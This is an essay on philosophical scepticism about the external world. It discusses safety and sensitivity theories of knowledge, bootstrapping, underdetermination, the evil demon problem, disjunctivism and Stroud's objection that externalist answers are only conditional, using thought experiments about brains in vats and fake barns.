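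Whether Ann's belief that her sight is reliable is also insensitive depends on how her sight would go wrong. It might have been *randomly* unreliable, a possibility Alvin Goldman considers. Cups would appear and disappear, and one glance would contradict the next, so she would notice. If her eyes had instead misled her systematically, she might never have found out. Her belief is sensitive if all the closest worlds where her sight is unreliable are of the random kind. Ann is therefore better placed than Roxanne in one respect. She can compare what she sees with what she feels, and she might find that they conflict. Her twin would find no conflict, because the computer keeps sight and touch consistent.

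### Whether knowledge is too easy

Cohen argued in a 2002 paper that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which you can gain knowledge from a source before you know that the source is reliable. He calls such knowledge "basic" and objects that allowing it makes further knowledge too easy to acquire.

In one of his examples, a father is buying a red table for his son. The boy worries that the table might be white but under red lights. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. It seems absurd that this reasoning could settle the question, but by closure it appears to do so if the father already knows that the table is red. Moore's inference from having hands to not being envatted has the same form.

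One could say that the only thing wrong with the father's answer is that it will not reassure his son. Peter Markie and James Pryor have defended replies of this kind, on which circular arguments may justify their conclusions even though they are unpersuasive. Roxanne is a difficult case for this view. Nobody has questioned her gauge, and she isn't trying to persuade anyone. She only wants to know whether the gauge is reliable, and it still seems that she cannot find out by bootstrapping.

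Barnett holds instead that you should not rely on a questionable source about anything, and that relying on it about its own reliability is a special case of this mistake. If so, Roxanne goes wrong at step 2, when she believes that the tank is full. She had no reason to trust the gauge about the tank, and the later steps only make this obvious.

This separates the question about Ann from the question about circularity. If perception is as questionable for Ann as the gauge is for Roxanne, Ann should not trust it even about the weather. Otherwise, her reliance on it may be legitimate, at least until she has some reason for doubt. A neo-Moorean can point out that Roxanne could have used a dipstick, whereas Ann has no independent way to check all her senses at once. The sceptic will reply that this makes Ann's position worse. They then disagree about whether you need a reason to trust a source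 before it can give you knowledge, and Roxanne's case does not show that you always do.

Suppose we insist on such a reason. Under Cohen's principle, a source can give you knowledge only if you know that it is reliable, but you need not know this *first*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you might therefore gain both pieces of knowledge at once, when your beliefs come to fit together well enough. But James Van Cleve objects that Roxanne could then follow the same steps as before. The only change would be that she came to know the premises only when she reached the conclusion.

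To block bootstrapping completely, the principle would have to say that you must know a source is reliable before you can learn anything from it. Together with a second plausible claim, this leads to an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion:

1. You can know something from a source only if you first know that the source is reliable.
2. You can know that a source is reliable only if you first know some of the things it tells you.

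You could use a second source to check the first, but then you would have to check the second, and you have only so many sources. If both claims are true, you can never begin, so you know nothing. Most philosophers would rather allow some knowledge that seems too easy than accept that conclusion.

Reid tried to avoid this result by denying the second claim. He held that we know by common sense, without inference, that our faculties are reliable. But if a guru cannot prove that he is reliable by citing his own record, it is hard to see how he could prove it by simply announcing it. A similar question arises about Kelp's recognitional ability if Ann uses it to establish that she can trust her own sense of the far-fetched.

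### Why a general account goes in a circle

In a 1994 paper, Sosa argued that we should not expect to avoid circularity altogether. You can explain how you know what time it is by mentioning your watch and its battery, because you are taking other knowledge for granted. But an explanation of how you know everything that you know must also rely on some claims. If you know these claims, they are among the things you set out to explain. If you do not know them, they cannot show that you know anything else.

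This circle arises because the question is so general. It would also arise for a theory that did not mention possible worlds, such as one that required you to be able to tell by reflection whether you know something. A critic who accepts such a theory cannot reject the safety account just because it has to apply to its defenders' beliefs. Similarly, a grammar of English can describe the sentences it is written in, and this is not a flaw in the grammar.

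A safety account also does not have to be circular as a definition. It explains knowledge in terms of belief, truth and closeness, which is not circular if we can measure closeness without first deciding who knows what. Williamson's version does not meet that condition, but he does not offer it as a definition.

Because the circle is inevitable, the safety theorist is no worse off than others who want a fully general account. But ancient sceptics used a similar circle as a reason to suspend judgement about everything, and a modern sceptic can say that we should do the same.

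Another problem is that if Ann may use perception to support perception, a crystal-gazer can surely consult her ball to check whether its past predictions were correct. If the ball confirms them all, she can conclude that crystal-gazing is reliable. Alston accepted that if crystal-gazing were reliable, we could show this from its record. But he thought that learning only this conditional about a source was like being given "a stone instead of bread", because we wanted to know which sources deserve our trust.

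Sosa answered that the crystal-gazer and the perceiver may both reason well and reach coherent beliefs, but crystal-gazing is in fact unreliable and perception is not. The crystal-gazer therefore does not know what she thinks she knows. She can defend herself in the same words as the perceiver, but they are false when she says them, just as "vat worlds are far from mine" is false when Ann's twin says it.

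The crystal-gazer can also check the ball against her senses. If it predicts a dry afternoon, she can look out of the window and see that it is raining. She then has evidence against the ball, unless she decides to believe it whenever it conflicts with her senses. Such checks give most people a good reason to trust perception more than crystal balls, but they do not distinguish Ann from her twin, whose experiences have never conflicted in a way that would reveal the vat.

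Sosa also distinguished animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge requires a true belief from a reliable source, and reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of how reliable your sources are. Ann can have both kinds of knowledge about her surroundings, while her twin has neither. Cohen and Van Cleve reply that Ann reaches reflective knowledge by the same easy steps. She uses her animal knowledge to build a track record for perception, then infers that perception is reliable. The distinction describes two things people might want from knowledge, but it doesn't give Ann a new way to find out whether perception is reliable.

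Pérez Chico, in *Metascepticismo y el proyecto epistemológico tradicional*, argues that the dispute between Sosa and Stroud is about what a successful theory of knowledge should achieve, not about circularity. This seems right about part of the dispute. A person can agree with Sosa that some circularity is unavoidable and still want more than the fact that Ann, unlike her envatted twin, happens to be right.

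### A twin who believes the worst

So far Ann's twin has believed that she is not in a vat. Suppose instead that she guesses that she *is* in one. Her belief is now true, but whether it is also safe depends on which worlds are close to V.

On a map, London is as far from a town as the town is from London. If closeness between worlds is also symmetric, A is as far from V as V is from A. On the map-like distances used earlier, B and C are also at least 7 away from V. So none of the worlds in the model where Ann has a body is close to her twin's world. Unless some other world without envatment is close to V, the twin's guess is true in every close world.

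| | She believes she is not envatted | She believes she is envatted |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, in A | True and safe | False |
| Her twin, in V | False | True and safe, if closeness is symmetric |

3:16 AM reports that Hawthorne raises a problem for safety theorists, who want to say that we know we are not brains in vats, but that brains in vats do not know they are not embodied. But if closeness between worlds is symmetric, the remoteness that makes our belief safe makes theirs safe too.

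A safety theorist can object that guessing is a bad method. If the twin had guessed about something else, she could easily have been wrong, so she fails the broader safety test. But suppose she instead has a lifelong, unshakeable conviction that she is in a vat, which came with her temperament and does not affect her other beliefs. She would have it in every close world, and the way she formed it produces no other beliefs. Her conviction passes even the broader test, yet she does not seem to know that she is envatted.

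Another response is to give up symmetry. What could easily happen often depends on where you start, as it is easier to fall into a well than to climb out. Hawthorne considers replacing closeness with a directional relation, so that one world can be relevant to another but not vice versa. A safety theorist could then say that A is relevant to what the twin knows, while V is not relevant to what Ann knows.

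It is hard to explain why A should be relevant to the twin. She has been in a vat all her life and could not easily have had a body, so the example of the well does not help. One could say instead that a world is relevant if people there have experiences like hers in the normal way, by using their eyes and ears. That would make A relevant to both twins and V relevant only to the envatted twin, since each twin's own world always counts. The twin's conviction would then be unsafe, provided she would still have it in A, and Ann's belief would remain safe. But vats would now count as remote because experiences there are not produced in the normal way, rather than because envatment could not easily happen, and the safety theorist would have to defend this appeal to normality separately.

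An ability condition offers another way to distinguish the twins. The pessimist in the vat is right because of her temperament, whereas Ann may be right because she can see her surroundings. This distinction is plausible if seeing gives Ann something that her twin lacks, such as better evidence, but then remoteness alone does not explain why Ann knows.

Nozick does not need to make closeness directional. If the pessimistic twin had not been envatted, she would have had the same temperament and still believed that she was, so her belief is insensitive. Ann's belief that she is not envatted is insensitive too. On his account, neither knows whether she is in a vat, though both have true beliefs about it.

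## Two people with the same evidence: does the sceptic need error to be close?

A safety theorist says that Ann knows she is not a brain in a vat because vat worlds are so far from hers that she could not easily be wrong. This answers a sceptic who thinks she could easily be wrong, but a sceptic can also agree that error is remote and object that Ann and her envatted twin have exactly the same experience. If that experience is all the evidence either of them has, Ann cannot tell from it which of the two she is.

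### An argument that leaves distance out

Philosophers call this the underdetermination argument, because your evidence does not determine which hypothesis is true. It runs:

1. If your evidence does not favour p over a rival that you know to be incompatible with p, then you do not know p.
2. Your evidence does not favour "I have hands" over "I am a handless brain in a vat", which you know to be incompatible with it.
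3. So you do not know that you have hands.

None of these steps depends on distance. If we move V from distance 9 to 90, or to 1, neither Ann's experience nor her twin's changes, so Ann's experience favours hands over vats no more and no less than before.

The woman who tossed a coin to decide whether to believe she was a brain in a vat shows why evidence might matter as well as how remote the possibility of error is. A broader safety test can explain why she lacks knowledge, but a more obvious explanation is that she has no evidence.

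The principle in step 1 requires less of your evidence than closure does. For example, evidence can favour the butler over the gardener as the culprit without justifying the belief that the gardener is innocent. Tana, in *Closure, Underdetermination, and the Peculiarity of Skeptical Scenarios*, therefore regards a sceptic who uses this principle as committed to less than one who uses closure. In another respect the sceptic who uses this principle is committed to more, because she has to say that your evidence does not favour having hands over being a brain in a vat at all, not just that it favours having hands too weakly for knowledge.

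Anthony Brueckner thought that the underdetermination argument was the more basic of the two and made the closure argument superfluous. Stewart Cohen disagreed, and Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, treats them as logically distinct problems. In any case, the underdetermination argument does not use closure, so giving up closure alone does not answer it.

Williamson (2016), in *Knowledge and Belief*, shows how extreme the sceptic's conclusion is. Someone who thinks that nothing about the world is certain can still say you are 99.9999 per cent likely to have hands. But if your evidence is neutral between having hands and being a handless brain in a vat, the two are equally probable, and since they cannot both be true, neither can be more than 50 per cent probable.

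### Why the evidence might be neutral

The usual reason for accepting step 2 is that your experience is compatible with both hypotheses. Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, replies that evidence often favours one of two hypotheses even when your experience is compatible with both. Suppose you roll a fair die and it lands out of sight. It might show a six, but you have good reason to think it shows a number from one to five.

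The sceptic can try the narrower principle that your evidence never favours anything over a rival hypothesis that guarantees your exact experience. The vat hypothesis can guarantee it by including a full description of that experience. But you can add the same description to the hypothesis that the die shows a six, and the die is still more likely to show one to five.

Smith also shows that the narrower principle is far more demanding than it looks. If your experience does not entail p, then p could be false while you were having it. "p is false, and I am having this experience" is then a rival to p. Because this rival entails that you have the experience, your evidence would not favour p over it. Your evidence could therefore favour p over all its rivals only if your experience entailed p, a requirement that nobody who rejects scepticism will accept.

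The die differs from the vat in one way that helps the sceptic, however. In terms of probability, your experience changes the odds like this:

> New odds of hands against vats = old odds × (how likely your experience is if you have hands ÷ how likely it is if you are envatted)

If the vat hypothesis guarantees your experience, that experience is no more probable if you have hands than if you are a brain in a vat. Looking therefore cannot favour hands over vats, just as it could not help with the disguised mules. If hands are more probable than vats now, they were already more probable before you looked. With the die, the odds were already 5 to 1 because of what you know about dice.

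Pritchard accepts that evidence can favour a hypothesis without entailing it, but denies that your evidence favours having hands over being a brain in a vat. Like Ann's twin, you would have the same beliefs about technology if you were in a vat, so he thinks you cannot appeal to them. Smith replies that this relies on the same faulty principle. That seems right, but it leaves open why having hands should start out more probable than being in a vat. Some philosophers say that having hands explains your experience better. Smith thinks non-sceptics need not give any explanation, since the sceptic has given them no good reason to treat the two as equally probable. The remoteness of vats does not provide an explanation either, because Ann could use it as evidence only if she knew that vats were remote, and the charge of circularity would return.

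### The demon's victim

Suppose a demon gives someone the same experiences as you. The victim thinks as carefully as you do, but nearly all her beliefs about the world are false. She does not know that she has hands, yet she seems as justified as you are in believing it. The case goes back to Lehrer and Cohen's *Justification, truth, and coherence* (1983), which credits Cohen with its criticisms of rival theories.

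Cohen was objecting to reliabilism about justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes a version on which whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it is reliable in the believer's own environment. The victim's senses are very unreliable in her environment, so this version implies that her beliefs are unjustified.

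The case also raises a problem for the appeal to remoteness. Vat worlds are far from Ann, but her twin lives in one. This might explain why Ann knows that she has hands while her twin lacks such knowledge. But if both are equally justified in believing that they have hands, the remoteness of vat worlds cannot be what justifies Ann, since her twin has the same justification without it. A safety theorist could therefore defend the claim that Ann knows she has hands and still be unable to tell a sceptic what justifies her belief.

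Cohen's judgement implies that Ann and her twin are both justified, so it is not sceptical in itself. To reach scepticism, you have to add that the victim's evidence is not good enough. Reed (2008), in *A new argument for skepticism*, finds this reasoning in the traditional sceptic. On this view, appearances make the victim's beliefs reasonable or blameless but bring her nowhere near the truth, so they are inadequate for her and also for you, since you rely on the same appearances. One could just as well start from the claim that you are justified and conclude that the victim is too.

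Some reliabilists accept Cohen's judgement and assess the victim's senses by how reliable they are in normal worlds, rather than in her own. Vat worlds are excluded because they are abnormal, however close they are to the believer, so they don't count against anyone's justification, even that of a brain in a vat.

Others deny that the victim is justified. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, distinguishes being justified from having an excuse. Williamson holds that you are justified in believing only what you know, but that a brain in a vat has a good excuse for its mistakes. *Why There is No Justified Belief at Demon Worlds* defends a similar conclusion, arguing that "justification" is a technical term for whatever does most to turn true belief into knowledge. Madison criticises the appeal to excuses in *On Justifications and Excuses*.

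One reason to share Madison's doubts is that some victims reason more carefully than others. Suppose two victims of the same demon believe the planet is warming. One has studied what seem to be the measurements, and the other believes it only because her friends would laugh at her if she didn't. The careful victim seems to have good reasons for her belief, not just a better excuse for being wrong.

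### Whether Ann has more evidence than her twin

Williamson's own reply to the underdetermination argument is that Ann and her twin do not have the same evidence. Ann is in what he calls the good case, where things are as they appear, and her twin is in the bad case. He asks why Ann's evidence should include only how things appear to her. It might also include the fact that she sees that she has hands, which her twin's evidence cannot include because the twin has no hands to see. If Ann's evidence does include this fact, it favours her having hands over her being a brain in a vat, and step 2 is false.

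The sceptic will object that the twin cannot tell that she lacks this evidence. Williamson answers that nobody can always tell what their evidence is. If you watch the sky darken for an hour at sunset, your evidence about its colour is so similar from one second to the next that, for all you can know, it is exactly the same. But if it never changed from one second to the next, it would be the same at the end of the hour as at the beginning, which it obviously is not. So your evidence must sometimes change without your being able to know that it has.

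This refutes the general principle that you can always know what your evidence is. But the changes in the sky are tiny, and Williamson thinks the difference between Ann and her twin is enormous. In *Knowledge First*, he uses a similar series of cases against the principle that justification is the same in any two cases you cannot tell apart, and notes that his opponents can retreat to cases in which appearances are exactly the same. The sky's appearance changes during the hour, but everything appears to Ann exactly as it does to her twin. Williamson has therefore removed one reason for thinking that Ann and her twin have the same evidence, but he has not shown that their evidence differs.

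For Williamson, the distance to V still matters indirectly. He identifies your evidence with what you know, so "I see that I have hands" is part of Ann's evidence only if she knows it. And he thinks she knows it only if she could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. If the gang near Suzy prevents her from knowing that she has hands, she also lacks that evidence.

Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, considers Williamson's account of evidence the best available, but thinks the demon's victim is the most serious problem for it. You know that glaciers are retreating, and this supports your belief that the planet is warming. The victim knows nothing of the kind, because it is false in her world. So she seems to have no evidence that her planet is warming, however carefully she has thought about it.

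Williamson used to answer that the victim does know how things *appear*, and that this is evidence. Kelly tests this answer with two victims who respond to appearances in the same way. When a red wall seems to be in front of them, both believe that there is a red wall, but only one also believes that there appears to be a red wall. On Williamson's earlier answer, only that victim has evidence for the wall, and it is hard to see why the extra belief should make her so much more rational. Williamson now says that the victims' evidence does not support their beliefs, and that we judge them favourably because they come from good habits of thought in bad surroundings.

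Kelly would rather allow that very different things can count as evidence, including what you know. Ann and her twin could then share enough evidence to make them both reasonable, while Ann also had evidence that favoured her having hands over her being a brain in a vat. This view fits our judgements about both women better than Williamson's does, though a sceptic will still deny that Ann has the extra evidence.

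### Seeing that something is so

Epistemological disjunctivists also hold that Ann has a reason that her twin lacks. In an example from Echeverri's *Epistemological Disjunctivism and the Conditionality Problem for Externalism*, Hannah sees asparagus on a market stand, in plain view and good light. According to disjunctivists, her reason for believing that it is there is that she *sees that* it is there. You cannot see that something is so unless it is so. Hannah's reason therefore entails that there is asparagus on the stand, and favours this over every incompatible hypothesis, including the hypothesis that she is envatted and the stand does not exist.

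Disjunctivists add that Hannah can know by reflection that she has this reason. Williamson makes no such general claim about evidence, since he thinks you cannot always know what yours is. (Whether disjunctivism would let Hannah claim to know about the asparagus once she had started to worry about vats is a further question.)

If Hannah sees that there is asparagus, then there is asparagus, however close the vat worlds are, so their remoteness does not matter to the entailment. But disjunctivists make their claim only about paradigmatic cases of perceptual knowledge, in which conditions are objectively good. If a nearby gang that puts people's brains in vats makes conditions bad for Suzy, then it does matter how close the vat worlds are.

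Smith thinks that disjunctivism is an overreaction to the underdetermination argument. Everyone has reason to favour the hidden die showing a number from one to five over its showing a six, even though nobody can see that it does. Disjunctivists must therefore accept that evidence can favour something without entailing it, and Smith thinks this is enough to reject the sceptic's reasoning. If Pritchard is right that this weaker kind of evidence cannot help against the vat hypothesis, disjunctivism has more to contribute. Echeverri thinks that disjunctivism answers the underdetermination argument but has no substantial advantage over some forms of externalism.

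### Knowledge without favouring evidence

An externalist can accept that Ann's evidence is neutral and reject step 1 instead. Neither Nozick's conditions for knowledge nor Sosa's original definition of safety refers to evidence. On this view, the remoteness of vat worlds may allow Ann to know that she has hands even if her evidence doesn't favour hands over vats.

As Smith reports, Pritchard answers by replacing "knowledge" with "rationally grounded knowledge" throughout the argument. The externalist then has no objection to step 1, and the remoteness of vats does not show that step 2 is false. *Ignorance and knowledge* similarly concludes that the neo-Moorean reply can use externalism to save knowledge from the sceptic, but only by giving up rationally grounded knowledge.

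This might not be troubling if it affected only beliefs like the belief that your toes are curled. But a detective who has identified the culprit after a year on the case surely has good grounds for her conclusion. To say so, an externalist has to explain how the detective's evidence favours that conclusion over sceptical alternatives, and so has to reject step 2 as well.

### Taking away the vat

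Baumann asks what the vat contributes to the argument. He sets aside the operation, the missing body and the strange wiring, which leaves the possibilities that your beliefs might be false or that the way you form them might be unreliable. He considers a sceptical argument based on each.

In the argument about falsehood, the sceptic claims that a belief about the world is knowledge only if you know that the belief is true, and that you can never know this. Baumann answers that if you can find out that there is a tree next to the house, you can find out almost as easily that it is *true* that there is one. You might also know about the tree without having the concept of truth.

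The argument about unreliability is similar, except that it requires you to know that the belief is reliable. Baumann asks why you would need to know that your eyesight is reliable to know about the tree, and why you could not use some of your beliefs to check others. The sceptic can answer only by adopting a particular theory of knowledge, and Baumann would sooner reconsider that theory than accept scepticism. He concludes that the mere possibility of error or unreliability is no threat.

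He also questions the principle behind the underdetermination argument. Suppose you don't know that the person you are talking to isn't your friend's identical twin. Many people would say that whether you know you are talking to your friend depends on whether there is such a twin, and perhaps on whether the twin is in town, which suggests that closeness matters. Baumann's version of the principle also covers your whole "epistemic position", which includes how reliable you are as well as your evidence. An externalist can say that Ann is in a better position with respect to hands than vats because her belief about her hands is reliable. To avoid this reply, the sceptic needs a version that is only about evidence.

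Baumann compares the vat hypothesis with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If you believe the conjecture but do not know whether it is true, you can still know that 2 + 2 = 4. Baumann thinks that not knowing whether you are a brain in a vat is equally irrelevant to whether you know that you have hands.

He goes further and argues that you can know you are not a *handless* brain in a vat. You know that 2 + 2 = 4, so you know it is not true both that 2 + 2 is something else and that Goldbach's conjecture is false. In the same way, if you know that you have hands, you know that you are not both handless and a brain in a vat.

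But learning that Goldbach's conjecture was false would give you no reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas learning that you were a brain in a vat would give you a strong reason to doubt that you had hands, because a computer might be producing your experience of them. For a closer comparison, suppose you use a calculator to work out that 37 × 24 = 888, and someone suggests that it shows 888 whatever you enter. This suggestion, unlike the suggestion that Goldbach's conjecture is false, concerns your reason for believing the answer.

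Baumann could reply that a brain in a vat might have reliable connections to the world. The sceptic can then leave out the vat and suggest that you would have the same experience of hands if you had none. Baumann sets this possibility aside because he has already rejected the arguments from falsehood and unreliability. The comparison with Goldbach's conjecture depends on those earlier criticisms and does not add to them.

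This reply does not depend on how remote the possibility of being envatted is, so it should work as well for Suzy as for you. That is hard to accept, because the gang makes it more than merely possible that she is envatted.

### Two drivers and two barns

Reed's own sceptical argument, published in *Philosophical Studies*, starts from someone who could easily have been wrong and draws a conclusion about someone who could not. Bridget and Cassandra both have excellent eyesight. Each is driving through the country when she sees a real barn and believes that it is one. Bridget is in an ordinary district, but Cassandra, like Goldman's driver, is surrounded by fakes. Reed argues as follows:

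1. Cassandra does not know that there is a barn in the field.
2. Bridget is just like Cassandra in all epistemic respects.
3. So Bridget does not know that there is a barn in the field.

When a sceptic compares you with a demon's victim, externalists can usually answer that your beliefs fit your surroundings and the victim's do not. That answer doesn't work here, because both drivers' beliefs are true. The drivers also have the same experience and reasons, so internalists cannot use these to distinguish them. Reliabilists cannot easily appeal to a difference in eyesight, because Cassandra's works as well as Bridget's and gives her true beliefs about the colour, size and shape of the buildings she passes.

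A safety theorist will say that Bridget's belief is safe and Cassandra's is not. Reed answers that whatever condition separates them has nothing to do with how well either forms her belief. Bridget is trying to find out what is in one field, not whether there are fakes in the others. Whether her belief is true also depends on the world outside her, but Reed thinks truth is different from that condition because she is trying to find the truth about the barn.

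Sosa rejects step 1 because he thinks Cassandra's belief is true through her competence and so counts as knowledge. Reed responds by continuing the story so that Cassandra passes two fakes, takes them for barns, and then learns that only one of her three beliefs is true. If she keeps the true belief, she is only guessing, although the experience that supports it has not changed. Reed infers that the experience was never good enough. But new information can destroy knowledge, so her ignorance now does not show that she was ignorant before. Reed replies that an observer who knew about the fakes would call her original grounds inadequate too, but Sosa could dispute this.

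The claim that the two drivers are alike in all epistemic respects is more doubtful. Bridget can tell barns from other things in her district, but Cassandra cannot in hers. Externalists think that whether you know something depends partly on your surroundings, just as whether a key opens a door depends partly on the lock. Reed has not shown that they are wrong, but he has identified a view they need to defend, for you and Suzy as well as for the drivers.

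## The shopper who asks whether she knows: does a conditional answer satisfy?

In Echeverri's example, Hannah sees asparagus on a market stand and phones her husband to ask whether he would like some for lunch. She has been writing a paper on scepticism, and after she hangs up she remembers the brain in a vat. If someone had recently put her brain in a vat, she would only seem to see asparagus, so she wonders whether she knows it is there.

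A safety theorist can offer her this reasoning:

1. I believe that there is asparagus on the stand.
2. If I could not easily have been wrong about this, then I know it.
3. I could not easily have been wrong about this.
4. So I know that there is asparagus on the stand.

Hannah gets the second line from the theory, leaving aside any further conditions on knowledge. She cannot get the third line from a theory of knowledge, because it is a claim about her eyes, the market and how remote vat worlds are. This is the conditionality problem, the complaint that externalism lets us say only that if certain facts hold, we have knowledge, and leaves us unable to say that they do hold.

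Ordinarily, Hannah could support the third line by touching the asparagus or asking the stallholder. But the vat hypothesis casts doubt on whatever she feels or hears, as well as on what she sees.

Like Ann, Hannah may have knowledge without knowing that vats are remote. But she has asked *whether* she knows, and to answer that she needs to find out whether they are. Echeverri compares externalist knowledge with that of chicken sexers, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. A chicken sexer who wondered whether she knew could wait for the chicks to grow up, but Hannah has no comparable way to check whether she is in a vat.

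### What Stroud wanted to understand

Stroud thought this problem prevents externalists from explaining human knowledge in the way philosophers want. His *Naturalized Epistemology* (1984) describes the traditional aim as assessing all our knowledge of the world at once, from a detached position. Mattey's *Skepticism* sets out the argument that Stroud built on this aim in a 1989 paper.

You can find out what someone is thinking by asking a close friend of his. But this cannot explain how anyone knows what other people think, because it relies on what you already know about the friend's mind. Similarly, you cannot explain how we know about physical objects in general by starting with what you know about some of them.

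Stroud concluded that a general explanation has to start from something that is not already knowledge of the world, such as how things look to you. You then need a link between how things look and how they are. If the link is only another fact about how things look, it does not take you beyond appearances. If it is a fact about the world, you are assuming some of the knowledge you set out to explain. Kant thought we could know the link by reason alone, but Stroud replied that we would then have to explain how we know anything that way.

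Externalists answer that the link has to exist, but you do not have to know about it. Stroud agreed that people can know things without knowing that they know them. In one of Colin Radford's examples, someone answers a question correctly without being able to say whether he remembered the answer. Stroud's objection concerns what happens when externalists apply their theory to themselves.

He imagined an externalist version of Descartes. The real Descartes tried to prove that God exists and would not deceive him, but he seemed to argue in a circle, because he relied on his clear and distinct ideas to prove that God made those ideas trustworthy. The externalist Descartes does not need a proof. He has knowledge as long as God exists and makes his clear and distinct ideas true, even if he never finds out about God. His theory also explains why his ideas are reliable. Yet few people would feel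 they now understood human knowledge, because they would want to know whether the story about God was true.

A scientist who explains knowledge by describing eyes and brains has much better evidence than this Descartes, by ordinary standards. But her evidence consists of observations, and she was supposed to be explaining how observation gives anyone knowledge. She understands how she knows things if her theory is true and she meets its conditions, and otherwise she does not. Stroud thought she would have to say, "I wonder whether I understand human knowledge or not", and that nobody could be content to end an inquiry there. A philosopher who explains our knowledge by the remoteness of vat worlds is in the same position. She may reply that her belief in the theory is safe, but then she needs to know whether it is safe.

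In 2004 Stroud compared an externalist who trusts perception with one who trusts a crystal ball. Sosa replied that perception is reliable and crystal-gazing is not. As Pritchard and Ranalli explain, Stroud was asking which of the two is better placed to understand how she knows. Suppose perception gives the perceiver only experiences and never by itself shows her how things are. She can then check her experiences only against more experiences, just as the gazer can check her images only against more images. One of them may have more true beliefs, but Stroud thought neither would be better placed to understand how she has knowledge.

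Stroud held that people often see that there is a table in the room, and know it by seeing it. He also thought that you can see that someone else sees the table. He called this the straightforward answer to how we know about the world, and he thought it was true. But he denied that it solves the philosophical problem, which in his view arises only if we first suppose that we never perceive how things are.

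This helps to explain Stroud's remark in his 1984 book that the question, as philosophers mean it, has only a sceptical answer. In *Against the conditional correctness of scepticism*, Hasanoglu (2016) quotes Stroud as saying in the same book that Descartes would be right about knowledge if he were right about perception. Ranalli uses "meta-epistemological scepticism" for the view that no explanation of how we know about the world can satisfy philosophers. Someone who holds this view can still accept that we know a great deal.

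An externalist can therefore ask why she should answer a question that depends on a mistaken view of perception. She can agree that Hannah sees that there is asparagus, and use safety to explain how seeing gives Hannah knowledge. Stroud replied that nobody needs a philosophical theory to learn that people know things by seeing them. Even if he is right, the externalist's theory could still help explain why Hannah knows and someone surrounded by wax asparagus does not.

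### Understanding and assurance

Philosophers often group Stroud with Fumerton because both find externalist answers to scepticism unsatisfying. But Pritchard and Ranalli argue that Stroud wants to understand how any knowledge of the world is possible, while Fumerton wants to be assured that particular beliefs are true.

Fumerton compares philosophers to a child who asks why the sky is blue. A parent talks about wavelengths, the child asks why those wavelengths look blue, and the parent eventually says that they just do, which leaves the child still curious. Fumerton thinks an epistemologist should be equally dissatisfied if someone tells her that her way of forming beliefs just is a good one. He thinks only direct acquaintance with the facts would end her questions.

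| | Fumerton | Stroud |
|---|---|---|
| Are we ever directly aware of facts about the world around us? | No | Yes, as when we see that there is a table in the room |
| Would such awareness give philosophers what they want? | Yes | No, because it would not explain how any such knowledge is possible |

Pritchard and Ranalli find Fumerton's answer to the second question easier to defend, because it is hard to say what more anyone could want than direct awareness of the facts.

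### A demon for internalists

In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Bergmann argues that almost every theory, externalist or not, gives the sceptic a conditional answer. He is mainly discussing justified belief. Suppose you hold that a belief about your surroundings is justified if it fits your experience. A demon could make your beliefs seem to fit your experience when they did not. If a sceptic asked how you knew this was not happening, you could not answer just by saying that your beliefs seem to fit.

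Fumerton's theory faces the same question, because people can think they are directly aware of a fact when they are not. You could retreat to beliefs that cannot be false, such as "I am having *this* experience". But a demon could make someone believe that the image in her mind's eye has 47 speckles and feel as sure as you do that her belief cannot be false.

A theory could avoid this problem by requiring only that everything seem in order to the believer, but then justification would be far too easy. It could instead require her to recognise that whatever supports her belief makes it reasonable. But this recognition would need its own support, which she would also have to recognise, and so on without end. Bergmann concludes that nobody would have justified beliefs on such a theory. He thinks we should accept conditional answers, since the alternatives are worse.

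This is a good reply to anyone who objects to conditional answers as such, but Hannah has a more specific difficulty, because whether vats are remote is part of what she and the sceptic disagree about. A sceptic about the external world normally lets her take for granted facts about her own mind, such as whether her belief fits her experience. An internalist who relies only on facts about experience avoids the disagreement over vats at first, but must still explain how those facts support a belief about asparagus, which Stroud's argument does not do.

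### Finding out whether the condition holds

Bergmann also points out that externalists can know that their conditions hold, even though they don't need to. Hannah believes that she is awake in a market and that nobody can keep a brain alive in a vat. If she knows both things, she can use them to support the premise that she could not easily have been wrong, and so conclude that she knows about the asparagus.

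Echeverri objects that if a hypothesis casts doubt on whether Hannah sees anything, she cannot dismiss it by citing what she sees. He concludes that once she has raised the question, she should suspend judgement about whether she sees the asparagus or only seems to.

Bergmann agrees that people who have suspended judgement about their senses cannot rely on them to settle the question. But he follows Pryor in holding that Hannah can still rely on what she sees if she only considers the vat hypothesis and is unmoved by it. She was confident when she phoned her husband, and remembering a thought experiment has given her no evidence that anyone has put her brain in a vat. So it is not obvious that she must suspend judgement.

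Even if she doesn't, her answer is still conditional. If her beliefs about markets and surgeons are knowledge, she knows that she could not easily have been wrong, but the sceptic can then ask about those beliefs. An externalist sees nothing wrong with this, because Hannah can have knowledge at each level without answering the question about the next. Someone with Stroud's aim will be dissatisfied at every level, because each answer leaves the question about the next level open.

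### Asking about everything at once

Echeverri traces the conditionality problem to a methodological rule he calls the Generality Requirement, under which a theory of knowledge should explain all our knowledge of the world at once. If Hannah has to set aside all her beliefs about the world before she begins, she cannot support a premise about how easily she could have been wrong. Echeverri thinks philosophers can reject the rule, start from the common-sense assumption that people often know what they see, and then describe how they know it.

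He admits that this does not help Hannah much. She thought of a hypothesis that casts doubt on all her evidence about the world. She did not adopt a rule of method, but in trying to dismiss the hypothesis she has to do without that evidence, just as if she had.

Echeverri therefore thinks that the conditionality problem has no solution, but that we can still deal with scepticism by treating it as a paradox, a set of plausible claims that seem to contradict each other. Resolving this paradox requires a consistent account of knowledge that fits our ordinary beliefs, but doesn't require proving to a sceptic that we know anything. Hannah may still be uneasy, and Echeverri compares her to a child who learns that everyone dies. The discovery may upset the child for years, even if she never believed she was immortal. Similarly, it may disturb us to learn that our knowledge ultimately depends on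 conditions we cannot vouch for, even though we never believed otherwise.

Leite, in *Epistemological Externalism and the Project of Traditional Epistemology*, argues that we have no good reason to take up the traditional project. He starts from a weak form of externalism, on which knowing something about the world depends on conditions in the world besides the truth of your belief. Gettier's cases and the fake-barn case make this hard to deny.

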